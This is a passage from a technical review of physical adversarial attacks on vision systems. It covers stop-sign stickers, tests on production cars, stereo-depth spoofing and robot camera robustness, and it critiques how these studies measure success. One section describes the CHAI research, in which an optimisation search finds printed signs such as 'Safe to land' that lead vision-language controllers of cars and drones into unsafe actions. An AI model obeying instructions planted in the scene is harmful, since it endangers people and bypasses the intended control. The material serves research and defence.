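A system that acts on video may wait for several matching frames before it accepts a sign. Suppose it confirms a stop sign after three correct frames in a row and has 30 frames in which to do so. Let p be the chance that any one frame is correct, and let $u_n$ be the chance that the sign is still unconfirmed after n frames. Then $u_0 = u_1 = u_2 = 1$, $u_3 = 1 - p^3$, and from the fourth frame on

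$$u_n = u_{n-1} - (1-p)\,p^3\,u_{n-4}$$

The last term is the chance that the system first confirms the sign at frame n, which requires three correct frames in a row, a wrong one just before them, and no earlier confirmation. If the frames are independent and an attack fools the model in 80% of them, the system still confirms the sign about 17% of the time. If the attack fools the model in 50% of frames, the system confirms the sign about 91% of the time, so the attack would seldom prevent recognition.

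Real frames aren't independent, because neighbouring ones share nearly the same distance, angle and light. One can model this by dividing the 30 frames into groups that succeed or fail together.

| How the frames vary | Confirmed if 80% of frames fail | Confirmed if 50% fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each frame independent | 17% | 91% |
| Groups of 3 identical frames | 89% | 99.9% |
| Groups of 10 identical frames | 49% | 88% |
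| All 30 frames identical | 20% | 50% |

Correlation over a few frames helps the system, because correct frames cluster and easily form a run of three. But when half the frames fail, correlation over the whole approach helps the attacker, because a sticker that works at the start keeps working. The share of failed frames is the same throughout each column, so a study that reports only this share omits much of what determines the outcome. It should also report the longest run of correct frames in each video, or publish the results frame by frame.

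### What a study has to compare

To attribute errors to an adversarial pattern, researchers need to compare the error rate with another one. The most basic comparison is with the unaltered object in the same place, photographed from the same positions in the same light. Di and colleagues photographed their wrapped car in the evening and found that YOLOv5 missed it 7.6% of the time, compared with 17.0% by day. They conclude that dim light weakens the camouflage. But their evening table has no result for the plain car, so the car may have been easier to detect in those photographs for some other reason.

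A study also needs to test a random pattern of the same size, in similar colours and on the same material, because any large bright sticker hides part of a sign and looks unusual. In *APRICOT*, round patches often made detectors report doughnuts and frisbees, and square ones led to kites, televisions and books. Some of the 43% untargeted rate may therefore come from the shape and bright colours of the paper, and an ordinary poster might have caused similar errors. The researchers trained a patch-finding model on patches of random noise, but they didn't photograph random patches to see how often those fooled the detectors. The 17% targeted rate is safer evidence of the pattern's effect, since a random pattern would rarely produce the chosen object. The test of patches that hide people from YOLOv2 included this control, and random pixels reduced detection far less than the optimised patches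 did, so most of the effect came from the optimised pattern.

The researcher's own opinion is weak evidence that people would still recognise the altered object. A better test is to ask people who haven't seen the object before to name it from the same pictures, without a list of options and with about as much time as the situation allows. The largest patches in the *REAP* tests are pairs of 10-by-20-inch panels, which would cover about 37% of a 36-inch stop sign. Most drivers would probably still recognise the red octagon, but a sign whose meaning depends on a number could become unreadable.

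Researchers should test an attack with cameras, distances and angles they did not use to design it. A search over many views adjusts the pattern to those views, so success there may not carry over to others. Hingun and colleagues designed each patch on a few photographs and tested it on different ones. Choosing the best of several printed patches causes a similar problem. If ten patches all have a true success rate of 50% and a researcher tries each in 20 photographs, the best one will score about 67% on average through luck alone. Researchers can correct for this by photographing the best patch again and reporting only the new result.

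### Do rendered tests predict real ones?

Large tests with printed patches are expensive, so the *REAP* benchmark uses a compromise. It contains 14,651 real signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world. For each sign, software works out a perspective transformation from four points on its edge, then estimates the light from the sign's own pixel values. A patch P becomes

$$P' = \alpha P + \beta$$

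where α adjusts the contrast and β the brightness. The patch therefore leans with the sign and darkens in shade. The attacker knows the detector's internals but has to use one design for every sign of a given type.

The researchers compared this with a common older method, in which the tester places a patch on a drawn sign, tilts the sign a little and pastes it onto a random background. The table gives the attack success rates for three detectors on the simpler version of the benchmark, which sorts the signs into 11 groups by shape and size.

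| Detector | Small patch, drawn signs | Small patch, real signs | Large patch, drawn signs | Large patch, real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The drawn signs were easier to attack than the real ones, even though the detectors recognised both almost equally well without patches. One reason is that the attacker designed the patch on the same drawn sign that appeared in the test, whereas real signs of one type differ in wear, light and angle. Lighting had a particularly large effect. Leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the attack success rate by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN.

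A high rate on a type of drawn sign also didn't predict a high rate on real signs of that type, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct the older results. Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less dangerous than earlier work suggested. That is fair for small patches, but large ones, about the size used in the earlier stop-sign experiments, still succeeded more than 80% of the time. The paper's text also understates how much a small patch increases missed signs on this version of the benchmark, giving 8 to 12 points where its table shows 23 to 32 for the undefended detectors. On the full version, with 100 types of sign, the increase is 11 to 18 points.

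These patches are still digital. To check their realism, the researchers photographed 11 signs in four settings, with and without a printed patch, and compared the 44 real patches with rendered ones. The typical error in pixel values was 0.110, or about 28 of the 255 brightness steps if the scale runs from 0 to 1. This test measured how closely a rendered patch resembles a printed one, but predicting real success requires knowing whether both fool a detector equally often. The Auburn group came closer to testing this by comparing the network's labels for paired photographs and renders.

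*APRICOT* does allow a comparison of digital and physical success rates, because Braunegg and colleagues also inserted their patches digitally into ordinary photographs. When patches were tested on the detector they were designed for, the targeted success rate was lower in the physical world than in the digital test, falling from 50% to 17% for Faster R-CNN, from 39% to 3% for RetinaNet and from 23% to 6% for SSD. The researchers say an attacker can develop a patch digitally with some confidence that it will work physically, though less often.

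Much of this fall may come from patch size. The digital patches filled 5% to 25% of the picture, while the photographed ones typically filled about 2%. Among patches that filled less than 10%, Faster R-CNN reported the chosen object in 7% of the digital pictures and 15% of the photographs, even though most of the printed patches were smaller. The untargeted rate for small patches fell from 80% to 41%, however, and the targeted rate also fell for the other two detectors. Still, the drop from 50% to 17% doesn't measure how much printing and photographing weaken an attack, because the two tests used patches of such different sizes.

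Di's March 2026 camouflage study compares all three stages: simulation, a scale model and a real car. Each cell gives the miss rate before and after the pattern was added to the car.

| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% → 59.5% | 31.6% → 19.8% | 3.9% → 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% → 63.2% | 39.7% → 47.3% | 4.7% → 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% → 63.3% | 32.8% → 62.8% | 0.0% → 2.5% |

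The simulation also ranked the detectors incorrectly. RT-DETR, a transformer, had the largest rise in misses in simulation and the smallest on the real car, and YOLOv5 had the reverse. The researchers describe the effect on YOLOv5 as about 60% weaker on the real car, because misses rose by 13 percentage points instead of 31. But the relative increase was larger on the real car, where YOLOv5 started with far fewer misses. They more than quadrupled there, compared with doubling in simulation.

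Some of the loss came from this experiment's setup, because the group had designed the pattern for another car and had to stretch, cut and enlarge it to fit the Peugeot. The group also took the two sets of photographs a week apart. Faster R-CNN and SSD missed the wrapped car 3.2 and 1.4 points less often than the plain one, which suggests that differences between the two sessions could account for a few points either way. RT-DETR's rise of 2.5 points is too small to attribute confidently to the camouflage. The experiment also didn't include a car in a random pattern for comparison.

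### Scoring schemes and reporting standards

The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* proposes hiPAA, a scheme that judges attacks on more than their success rate. Its six criteria are effectiveness, robustness, stealth, aesthetics, practicality and cost. Separate ratings are useful because an attack that always works may be too conspicuous or expensive to use. Combining them into one number is riskier because the ranking can depend on how the criteria are weighted. Suppose one attack gets five stars for effectiveness and one for stealth, and another gets three and four. The second scores higher, seven to six, if both criteria count equally, but the first scores higher, 11 to 10, if effectiveness counts double.

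A review from April 2026, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro), recommends that studies of camera networks report whether an error lasts and whether it also affects thermal cameras, which many systems use at night. It also recommends that studies vary the camera and the distance, and describe what carries the pattern, since a large printed board and an ordinary-looking shirt pose different threats.

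The review arranges tests in five stages. The first uses digital tests on single frames, and the second uses short-range laboratory tests with a printed or wearable pattern. The third varies the distance and the camera's processing. The fourth checks whether the system keeps each person's identity correct throughout a video. The fifth adds thermal cameras and patterns the wearer can switch on when needed.

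Dela Cruz and colleagues say that most papers cover only the early stages, but don't give a count. Their recommendations would make it clearer which situations a result applies to. However, they don't ask for a random-pattern control or an uncertainty interval around the success rate, so a study could complete all five stages without showing whether the pattern caused the errors.

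## Do these errors change what a car, camera network or robot does?

Some of these errors change what a system does, but many single-frame errors disappear before they affect how a vehicle moves. In tests of four recent production cars, 28 of 30 attacks on road signs failed completely, while the other two made one car miss a stop sign every time. A printed sentence can also change the decision of a controller built on a vision-language model, even when the controller has recognised everything in the scene correctly.

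### From a camera frame to the brakes

Driving software usually works in stages. A detector labels the objects in each frame, and a tracker links detections of the same object across frames to estimate its position and speed. The software may check the result against a map or other sensors, such as radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A planner then chooses a path and speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

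The tracker absorbs brief errors. It typically starts following an object after H detections in a row and drops it only after R misses in a row. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, give H = 4 and R = 6 for Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and R = 40 for a research system. If an attack hides a sign in a share q of frames, independently of one another, the chance that R given frames all miss it is

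$$q^R$$

With q = 0.6, this is about 5% for six frames and practically zero for 40. But an attacker could also target the tracker. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, cites several published attacks on object trackers.

A map can make up for a longer error. If the map contains a stop sign, the planner can stop the car even when the camera never detects the sign. But a map doesn't contain pedestrians or temporary signs. Radar or lidar may detect a pedestrian the camera missed, though neither can read a printed speed limit.

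Missing a stop sign matters only if the error lasts until the car can no longer stop in time. At speed v and deceleration a, the braking distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car braking hard, at 6 m/s², stops in about 10 metres from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. A sticker that works only from 5 metres away therefore takes effect too late to keep the car from stopping at the sign. One that works only from 40 metres away also fails, because the detector will find the sign as the car gets closer. The car's inertia also limits the effect of brief false alarms. At 20 frames a second, a braking command that lasts one frame slows the car by only 0.3 m/s.

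A camera network's final action is usually an alert or a record that a certain person was in a certain place. Its tracker can also bridge a few missed frames, but an error that breaks a track may cause the system to count one person as two. As Dela Cruz and colleagues noted, most surveillance studies don't test these later stages, so there is less evidence about them than for cars.

### Stop-sign stickers in driving software

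The 2023 study tested whether published stop-sign attacks would make a simulated car run the sign. Wang's group, at the University of California, Irvine, printed signs from three attack methods, including Eykholt and colleagues' sticker method. They filmed the signs from the roadside, 4 to 45 metres away, and measured how often four detectors found the signs. They then ran a driving simulator with a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers, randomly deleting detections to match the measured rates.

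The attacks hid the stop sign from the detector in up to 71.2% of frames on average. But at 25, 30 and 35 mph, the car never ran an altered sign in cases where it reliably stopped for a clean one. In one example, the car needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph, and the detector found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames at distances of 15 to 20 metres.

The 71.2% also overstates the attack's effect. It is the average over nine distance ranges for the detector YOLO v2, which could not detect even a clean sign beyond 20 metres. By the same calculation, the clean sign scores 66.4%, so the stickers added only about five percentage points.

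Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the distances that matter. Earlier methods had practised on signs of all sizes equally, but an approaching car doesn't see all sizes equally often. A sign of width L at distance D appears s pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels:

$$s = \frac{fL}{D}, \qquad \text{so at constant speed} \quad p(s) \propto \frac{1}{s^2}$$

The car therefore spends about four times as many frames with the sign near 30 pixels wide as with it near 60. The new method follows this distribution and concentrates on distances between the braking point and the farthest point where the detector can find an unaltered sign. On average, the share of runs in which the car passed the stop line rose from zero to about 70%. Against YOLOv5, the share was 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. A faster car must start braking farther away, where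 the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide.

The original result of zero also depended on how hard the car could brake. At 35 mph, with gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², the car ran the stop sign under one of the unmodified attacks in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of another driving system, Autoware. The group gives no result for a sign without the attack under these conditions, so some of those failures might have happened anyway.

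Hiding a pedestrian was easier. An existing adversarial T-shirt design caused collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and a redesigned version caused them in 82%. Again, neither was compared with a plain shirt. The results varied widely, from no collisions at 25 mph with YOLOv3 or YOLOv5 to a collision in every run at 30 mph with YOLOv2.

These simulations may underestimate the attacks because they delete detections at random, which scatters the misses. A real sticker can cause a long run of misses, and the tracker drops the sign only after a long run.

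### Four production cars on a rooftop

The same group, Wang, Xie and colleagues, later tested real cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader, but it was unclear how many other cars would be vulnerable. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, the group tested four of these five cars: a 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and a 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They don't disclose which car they left out or which result belongs to which car.

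The group drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in bright sunshine. The attacks were black-box, so the group designed stickers to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign from one of two public detectors, YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN, and relied on the stickers also fooling the car's own software. Three published methods and two detectors gave six sticker designs for each kind of sign, and the group tried each design three times.

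| Car | Stop-sign designs that worked | Speed-limit designs that worked | Stored a sign after it disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 of 6 | Not supported | No |
| C2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Not supported | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Not supported | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) succeeded, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the methods. The most successful method in those papers, with a reported transfer rate of 89.8%, failed on all four cars. The group recreated the attacks because their inventors hadn't released the code, so imperfect copies could account for some of the failures.

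Despite the low average, C2 missed the stop sign in all three attempts with each of the two successful designs. But three attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The Wilson interval used earlier still works when every attempt has the same result, although Wang and colleagues argue that they can't calculate statistical uncertainty in that case. For three successes out of three, the interval runs from 44% to 100%, and for three failures, from 0% to 56%. Some of the 28 apparent failures could therefore be attacks that occasionally work.

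The group also estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate is too high because it counts every car sold by the five brands, including the one the group did not test, and assumes that all of a brand's models use the same software.

In this study, an attack succeeded if the correct sign didn't appear on the dashboard when it should have. An attentive driver would still see the real sign and stop. The error is more dangerous in a car that responds to detected signs on its own, but the researchers didn't test whether any car braked or changed speed.

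### What happens when a car stores the sign

Three of the four cars stored a sign once they detected it. The researchers showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 still treated the sign as present every time. A tracker usually drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they passed it.

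This makes a sign much harder to hide. Divide the approach into m intervals, each just long enough for the car to detect and store the sign. Let $h_j$ be the chance that an attack hides a real sign throughout interval j, and $a_j$ the chance that it makes a fake sign appear in that interval. If the intervals are independent, then over the whole approach

$$P(\text{hidden}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} h_j, \qquad P(\text{fake sign stored}) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - a_j)$$

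If the attack has an 80% chance of working in each of five intervals, it hides a real sign on only 33% of approaches but makes a fake sign appear on more than 99.9%. Even with a 50% chance per interval, a fake sign would appear on 97% of approaches.

Wang's group used this model to recalculate the success of the three hiding attacks in white-box tests. Eykholt's method hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated success over a whole approach was 6.6%. For the other two methods, success fell from 87.1% to 45.1% and from 47.5% to 5.2%. These estimates are rough because they use the share of missed frames in place of $h_j$. If an attack hides a sign in 80% of frames, the detector still sees the sign several times a second. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows how many frames a car needs before it stores a sign.

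This memory can't fully explain the rooftop results either, because C1 didn't store signs but resisted all six stop-sign designs, while C2 did store them and was the only car fooled. The slow speed probably helped all the cars. Driving 50 metres takes 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph, so on a normal road the software would have far fewer chances to detect the sign.

Single-frame success rates therefore tend to overstate the danger of hiding a sign, but they can understate the danger of a fake one. When the group used the same method to create fake stop signs instead of hiding real ones, it estimated the success rate over a whole approach at 87.6% on the detector the attack was designed for and 64.2% on others. The group didn't test fake signs on the four cars.

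### Repeated stripes and false distances

Some systems use two cameras side by side to measure distance. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. If the cameras are B metres apart and the shift is d pixels, the distance is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

Suppose f is 1,000 pixels and B is 0.3 metres. A car 15 metres away produces a shift of 20 pixels. If the back of the car has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the software may match a stripe with the one next to it and get a shift of 30 or 10 pixels. The planner would then receive a distance of 10 or 30 metres, even if the system had recognised the car correctly.

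*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, a September 2026 announcement from the University of Florida, describes this problem across several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made a self-driving system underestimate the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger braking. The team used simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled test site. Rampazzi points out that ordinary objects such as fences can have the same effect without an attacker. The announcement gives no success rates or driving speeds, so it shows that the error can trigger braking but not how often it does.

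*DepthVanish* (2025) reports that repeating a texture across a printed patch worked poorly in the physical world, but leaving regular gaps between the copies made the attack much more effective, including against Intel's RealSense depth camera. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes physical tests from a ground vehicle with cameras mounted about as high as an SUV's. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), a camouflage pattern caused depth errors in a complete driving system, which then missed obstacles and planned faulty paths.

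A separate distance sensor might catch these errors. *DoubleStar* (2021), an earlier attack on stereo cameras, may fail on vehicles that also use lidar or radar, as its designers acknowledge. But a second sensor can add its own errors. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), mirrors made a nonexistent vehicle appear in lidar data, and the driving software ordered a stop. If the software brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, adding a second sensor means the car misses fewer real obstacles but brakes for more false ones.

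Connected cars could also spread a false alarm. *PHANTOM* (2025) describes patterns that look like solid obstacles from a particular viewpoint. A car that mistook one for an obstacle would brake and send an emergency warning to vehicles within 300 metres. Those vehicles might then brake or change route even though their own cameras had detected nothing unusual.

### Signs that give orders

A tracker offers little protection when the camera has seen the scene correctly. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied vision-language models that choose an action for a car or drone. They placed printed text in the scene, such as "PROCEED ONWARD", and the models often treated it as an instruction. These signs only partly fit the usual idea of an adversarial example, because a person reads the same words as the model, though the person would know not to obey a sign directing the car into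 an obstacle.

Finding a sign that works takes some searching. A language model suggests short phrases, tests them on pictures of the scene and uses the results to suggest better ones. A second search then adjusts the colours and chooses among the phrases. For pictures $I_1$ to $I_n$, it looks for the sign design π that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(p,\, g(I_i, \pi)) = y_i\big]$$

Here g adds the sign to a picture, p is the system's usual prompt, f is the model, and the bracket equals 1 when the model gives the attacker's chosen answer $y_i$. The attacker needs to know the prompt and be able to query the model, but doesn't need access to its internals.

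The table shows how often two models gave the answer the attacker wanted. The pictures in the first three rows were not used to design the signs. DriveLM is a driving system that prompts the model with a series of questions about the road, and CloudTrack is a system that drones use to find a vehicle from a description.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
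|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a safe roof for a drone | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Find a police car (CloudTrack) | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Choose a driving action (DriveLM) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

On the pictures used to design the signs, GPT-4o's attack rates were 81.8% for DriveLM and 72.8% for the drone landing. The 68.1% landing figure in The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* comes from the paper's first version. InternVL2.5 often chose the dangerous action without any sign, so its attack rates overstate the signs' effect. For DriveLM, the sign added only 18 percentage points.

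The words on a sign mattered more than its design. In the landing task, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours fooled GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% for poorly chosen words in optimised colours. Combining well-chosen words with optimised colours raised the rate to 72.8%.

Most of these tests measured the model's answer rather than a vehicle's movement. For the robot car, the researchers photographed an obstacle from the car's camera under different conditions and recorded whether the model output a command to continue. In one case, GPT-4o's response identified the obstacle and the risk of a collision but still included a command to proceed because of the sign. A separate emergency brake might have prevented the crash.

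Burbano and colleagues tested the whole process for the drone in a flight simulator. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. With a "Safe to land" sign on the debris-covered roof, it landed on that roof in 92% of runs, even though its height, angle and light changed during the approach. Seeing the sign in many frames didn't protect the drone, because the model could read the same instruction in each one.

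This supports the concern that language-driven controllers create a new route for attacks. The reassuring results for stop-sign stickers also don't apply to these systems, because tracking protects against brief errors and a readable sign can cause a lasting one. But the researchers tested two general-purpose models from 2024, not newer models or the software in a production car.

UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) presents the work as a way to find these weaknesses so that developers can defend against them. The signs, like the other attacks described here, were made for research and are not evidence that anyone has used such an attack maliciously on public roads. None of these studies attributes a real crash to an adversarial example. The Auburn group cites a fatal Tesla crash but does not suggest that anyone had tampered with the truck involved.

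### Robot arms and a moved camera

Moving a robot's camera can make the robot fail, even without an attacker. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a typed instruction and output a robot's movements. The models controlled a simulated robot arm in household tasks such as picking up a can of soup. The researchers changed one thing at a time, including the position and angle of the camera, the lighting and the arm's starting position.

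Six of the models had completed more than 90% of the original tasks. The table shows their success rates after three of the changes.

| Model | Original | Camera moved | Light changed | Arm's start changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 37.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, mixed training | 97.6% | 57.9% | 91.6% | 30.6% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% | 87.9% | 36.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% | 43.7% |
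| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 6.6% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 59.1% | 50.3% |

Moving the camera lowered the success rate of three of the models from above 90% to below 30%, and that of the other three to just under 60%. A camera on the robot's wrist seems to help. OpenVLA-OFT completed 59.7% of tasks with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. The wrist camera moves with the arm, so its view of the gripper stays the same when someone moves the main camera.

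A robot could recognise a soup can correctly and still reach for the wrong place, because it has to convert the can's place in the picture into an arm movement, and that conversion changes with the camera's position. These failures therefore aren't necessarily recognition errors. The models also did much worse when the researchers moved the objects, but extra objects on the table barely affected several of them. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorised where the target usually was.

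In *LIBERO-Plus*, the typed instructions often had little effect. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot often still went for the original object. This is almost the opposite of the *CHAI* result, where text influenced the models too much. A language input therefore doesn't necessarily make a robot vulnerable to printed orders, although *LIBERO-Plus* didn't test signs in the scene.

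Newer models do much better on the benchmark overall. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports success in 87.8% of the altered tasks, 2.1 points more than π0.5, the strongest of the other models it compares. Its success rate on the original tasks is 98.2%. The largest gains came on tasks with a different starting position for the arm, different instructions or image noise. The researchers say their method doesn't by itself solve the problem of a moved camera.

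## What makes models less sensitive to pose, light and printed patterns?

Training on difficult views makes models less sensitive to pose. The gains are large on rendered objects but much smaller on real photographs. Larger training sets also help with unusual poses, and anti-aliasing filters help with small shifts. Hiding parts of a picture protects some classifiers against small patches. Defences against light have the least evidence supporting them. None of these remedies covers all three problems.

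### Training on the worst viewpoints

The Auburn group's adversarial training worked well on the objects in the training set but poorly on new ones. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, used 900 training objects instead of 30, and kept searching for new bad viewpoints as the network improved. Their method, VIAT, solves

$$\min_{W} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{p(v_i)} \Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{v_i \sim p(v_i)}\, L\big(f_W(R(v_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda H\big(p(v_i)\big) \Big]$$

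Here $v_i$ is the set of six numbers that describe the camera's view of object i, R renders that view, and L is the classifier's loss. The inner step (max) searches for a distribution p of viewpoints with high loss. The outer step (min) adjusts the network's weights W to lower the loss on those viewpoints. The entropy H is larger when the viewpoints are more spread out, so including it steers the search toward several high-loss regions instead of a single view.

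This variety matters because a network can learn to handle one bad view and still fail on others. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), a longer version of the paper, warns that the viewpoints become less varied during training, causing the network to overfit to a narrow range. VIAT counters this by sharing viewpoints between objects of the same category, since views that make one sofa hard to recognise tend to make other sofas hard to recognise too.

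The researchers tested the networks on 100 new objects, one from each training category. The table compares VIAT with adding renders of usual or random views to the training set.

| Training | ResNet-50, ordinary photos | ResNet-50, worst viewpoints | ViT-B/16, ordinary photos | ViT-B/16, worst viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Usual views added | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
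| Random views added | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| VIAT | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

VIAT therefore helped with new objects, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Random views alone gave about half of the improvement for ResNet-50 and 70% for ViT-B/16.

Having nine training objects per category probably explains some of the improvement over the Auburn result, but the two tests also used different networks and ranges of poses. VIAT's 3D reconstructions were made from pictures taken from the upper hemisphere, which showed little of an object's underside. The test also included only categories from the training set, so it can't show whether a network that has learned to recognise sofas from odd angles would do any better on an unfamiliar kind of object.

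### From renders to photographs

On real photographs, VIAT helped much less. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet and from 64.7% to 66.0% on CO3D. In videos of five kinds of everyday object, the gains ranged from less than half a point for shoes to 5.5 points for cameras. Smaller gains are to be expected, because nobody chose these pictures to show the network's worst view. But ResNet-50 still got more than 60% of the ObjectNet photographs wrong, so it had a lot of room to improve. It may have partly learned to recognise the look of the renders.

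VIAT is also slow, taking about 400 GPU hours to train ResNet-50 on 1,000 objects. *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that takes less computation, for vision-language models such as CLIP. It uses a fixed collection of 4.6 million captioned pictures, showing about 95,000 objects from many angles, and changes less than 5% of the model's parameters.

The model turns view j of object i into a list of numbers, $z_{ij}$. The method calculates a weighted average $c_i$ of each object's views, finds the five views farthest from it, and pulls them closer:

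$$\min_{W}\Big[\, L_{ITC} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in O_i} \max\big(d(z_{ij}, c_i) + m,\; 0\big) \Big]$$

$O_i$ is the set of five outlying views, d measures distance and m is a margin. The first term, $L_{ITC}$, keeps pictures matched to their captions. Moving only the outliers is meant to preserve the rest of what the model has learned.

The method raised the average accuracy of three OpenCLIP models across four viewpoint benchmarks by 8.9 to 10.2 points. The largest gains, of 16.6 to 22.4 points, were on ImageNet-V+, whose renders apparently show 3D objects that are also in the training collection. Without that benchmark, the average gain for the ViT-B/16 model falls from 10.2 points to 7.8.

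Results on real photographs of unusual poses were mixed. The OpenCLIP models gained 4.9 to 8.4 points, but the largest MetaCLIP model, which had started with a higher score, lost 1.9. Ruan and colleagues also put a tuned version of CLIP into LLaVA and tested how well it described pictures. The smaller LLaVA model's share of correct descriptions rose from 20.4% to 26.4% on ImageNet-V+, but only from 46.4% to 46.5% on the real photographs.

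The tuning lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by 4.5 to 10.8 points on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures, and by 3.2 to 10.7 points on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other artistic versions of objects. The overall averages partly hide these drops. Accuracy on ImageNet itself rose, but the tuning had included ImageNet's training photographs.

Newer models are still sensitive to changes of viewpoint. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested several vision transformers, including DINOv3, on marking out objects from new angles, and all of them lost accuracy. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested how well vision-language models judge the progress of a task. Only explicit training made their performance robust across views, and asking them to reason step by step helped little.

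### Robots with a moved camera

A robot's camera can move from the position it had during training. *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the robot's model unchanged and uses a second network to redraw each picture as the camera would have seen it from its original position. In simulation, the robot model π0.5 completed 69.9% of tasks with the main camera moved, and 94.5% with this correction. When π0.5 was instead trained on many camera positions, it completed 87.2%, and the researchers found that such training gradually made it worse at the original view.

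The method depends on good redrawing. On the hardest group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 49.0% of the time with no correction, 33.2% with a redrawing network that had never seen simulated scenes, and 88.6% after that network had trained on some. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that redrawing can fail when a single camera has moved a long way or when objects hide much of the scene. Redrawing adds about 30 milliseconds per frame, and the system has to know where the camera is. For handheld cameras, the researchers tracked the position with printed markers on the table.

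CamVLA, from July 2026, doesn't need to be told the camera's position. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, have the model predict a movement as it would appear in the picture, $\Delta p_c$, along with the camera's rotation relative to the robot, R. A simple calculation gives the movement that the robot should make:

$$\Delta p_b = R\,\Delta p_c$$

If the camera has turned 15° and the robot doesn't allow for it, a 10-centimetre movement ends about 2.6 centimetres from the target. This error doesn't depend on the camera's distance from the robot, because only the change in the gripper's position matters.

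In simulation, adding CamVLA raised the success rate on unseen viewpoints from 28.4% to 38.4% for GR00T N1.7, a robot model from NVIDIA, and from 33.2% to 51.4% for another model, π0. Each of these viewpoints was only 5° from one used in training. When the training views were 45° apart, π0's success rate rose only from 16.8% to 21.2%. Giving the model the true camera position raised the rate to just 26.3%, so most of the remaining difficulty came from the unfamiliar appearance of the scene rather than errors in estimating R.

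On a real robot, turning the camera by 15° cut GR00T's success rate from 64.7% to 14.7%. With CamVLA, the rate fell from 80.7% to 33.0%. CamVLA raised the success rate by 16 points before the camera moved and by 18 points afterwards, so much of its benefit wasn't specific to the new view. The researchers didn't test larger turns because both versions already did badly at 15°.

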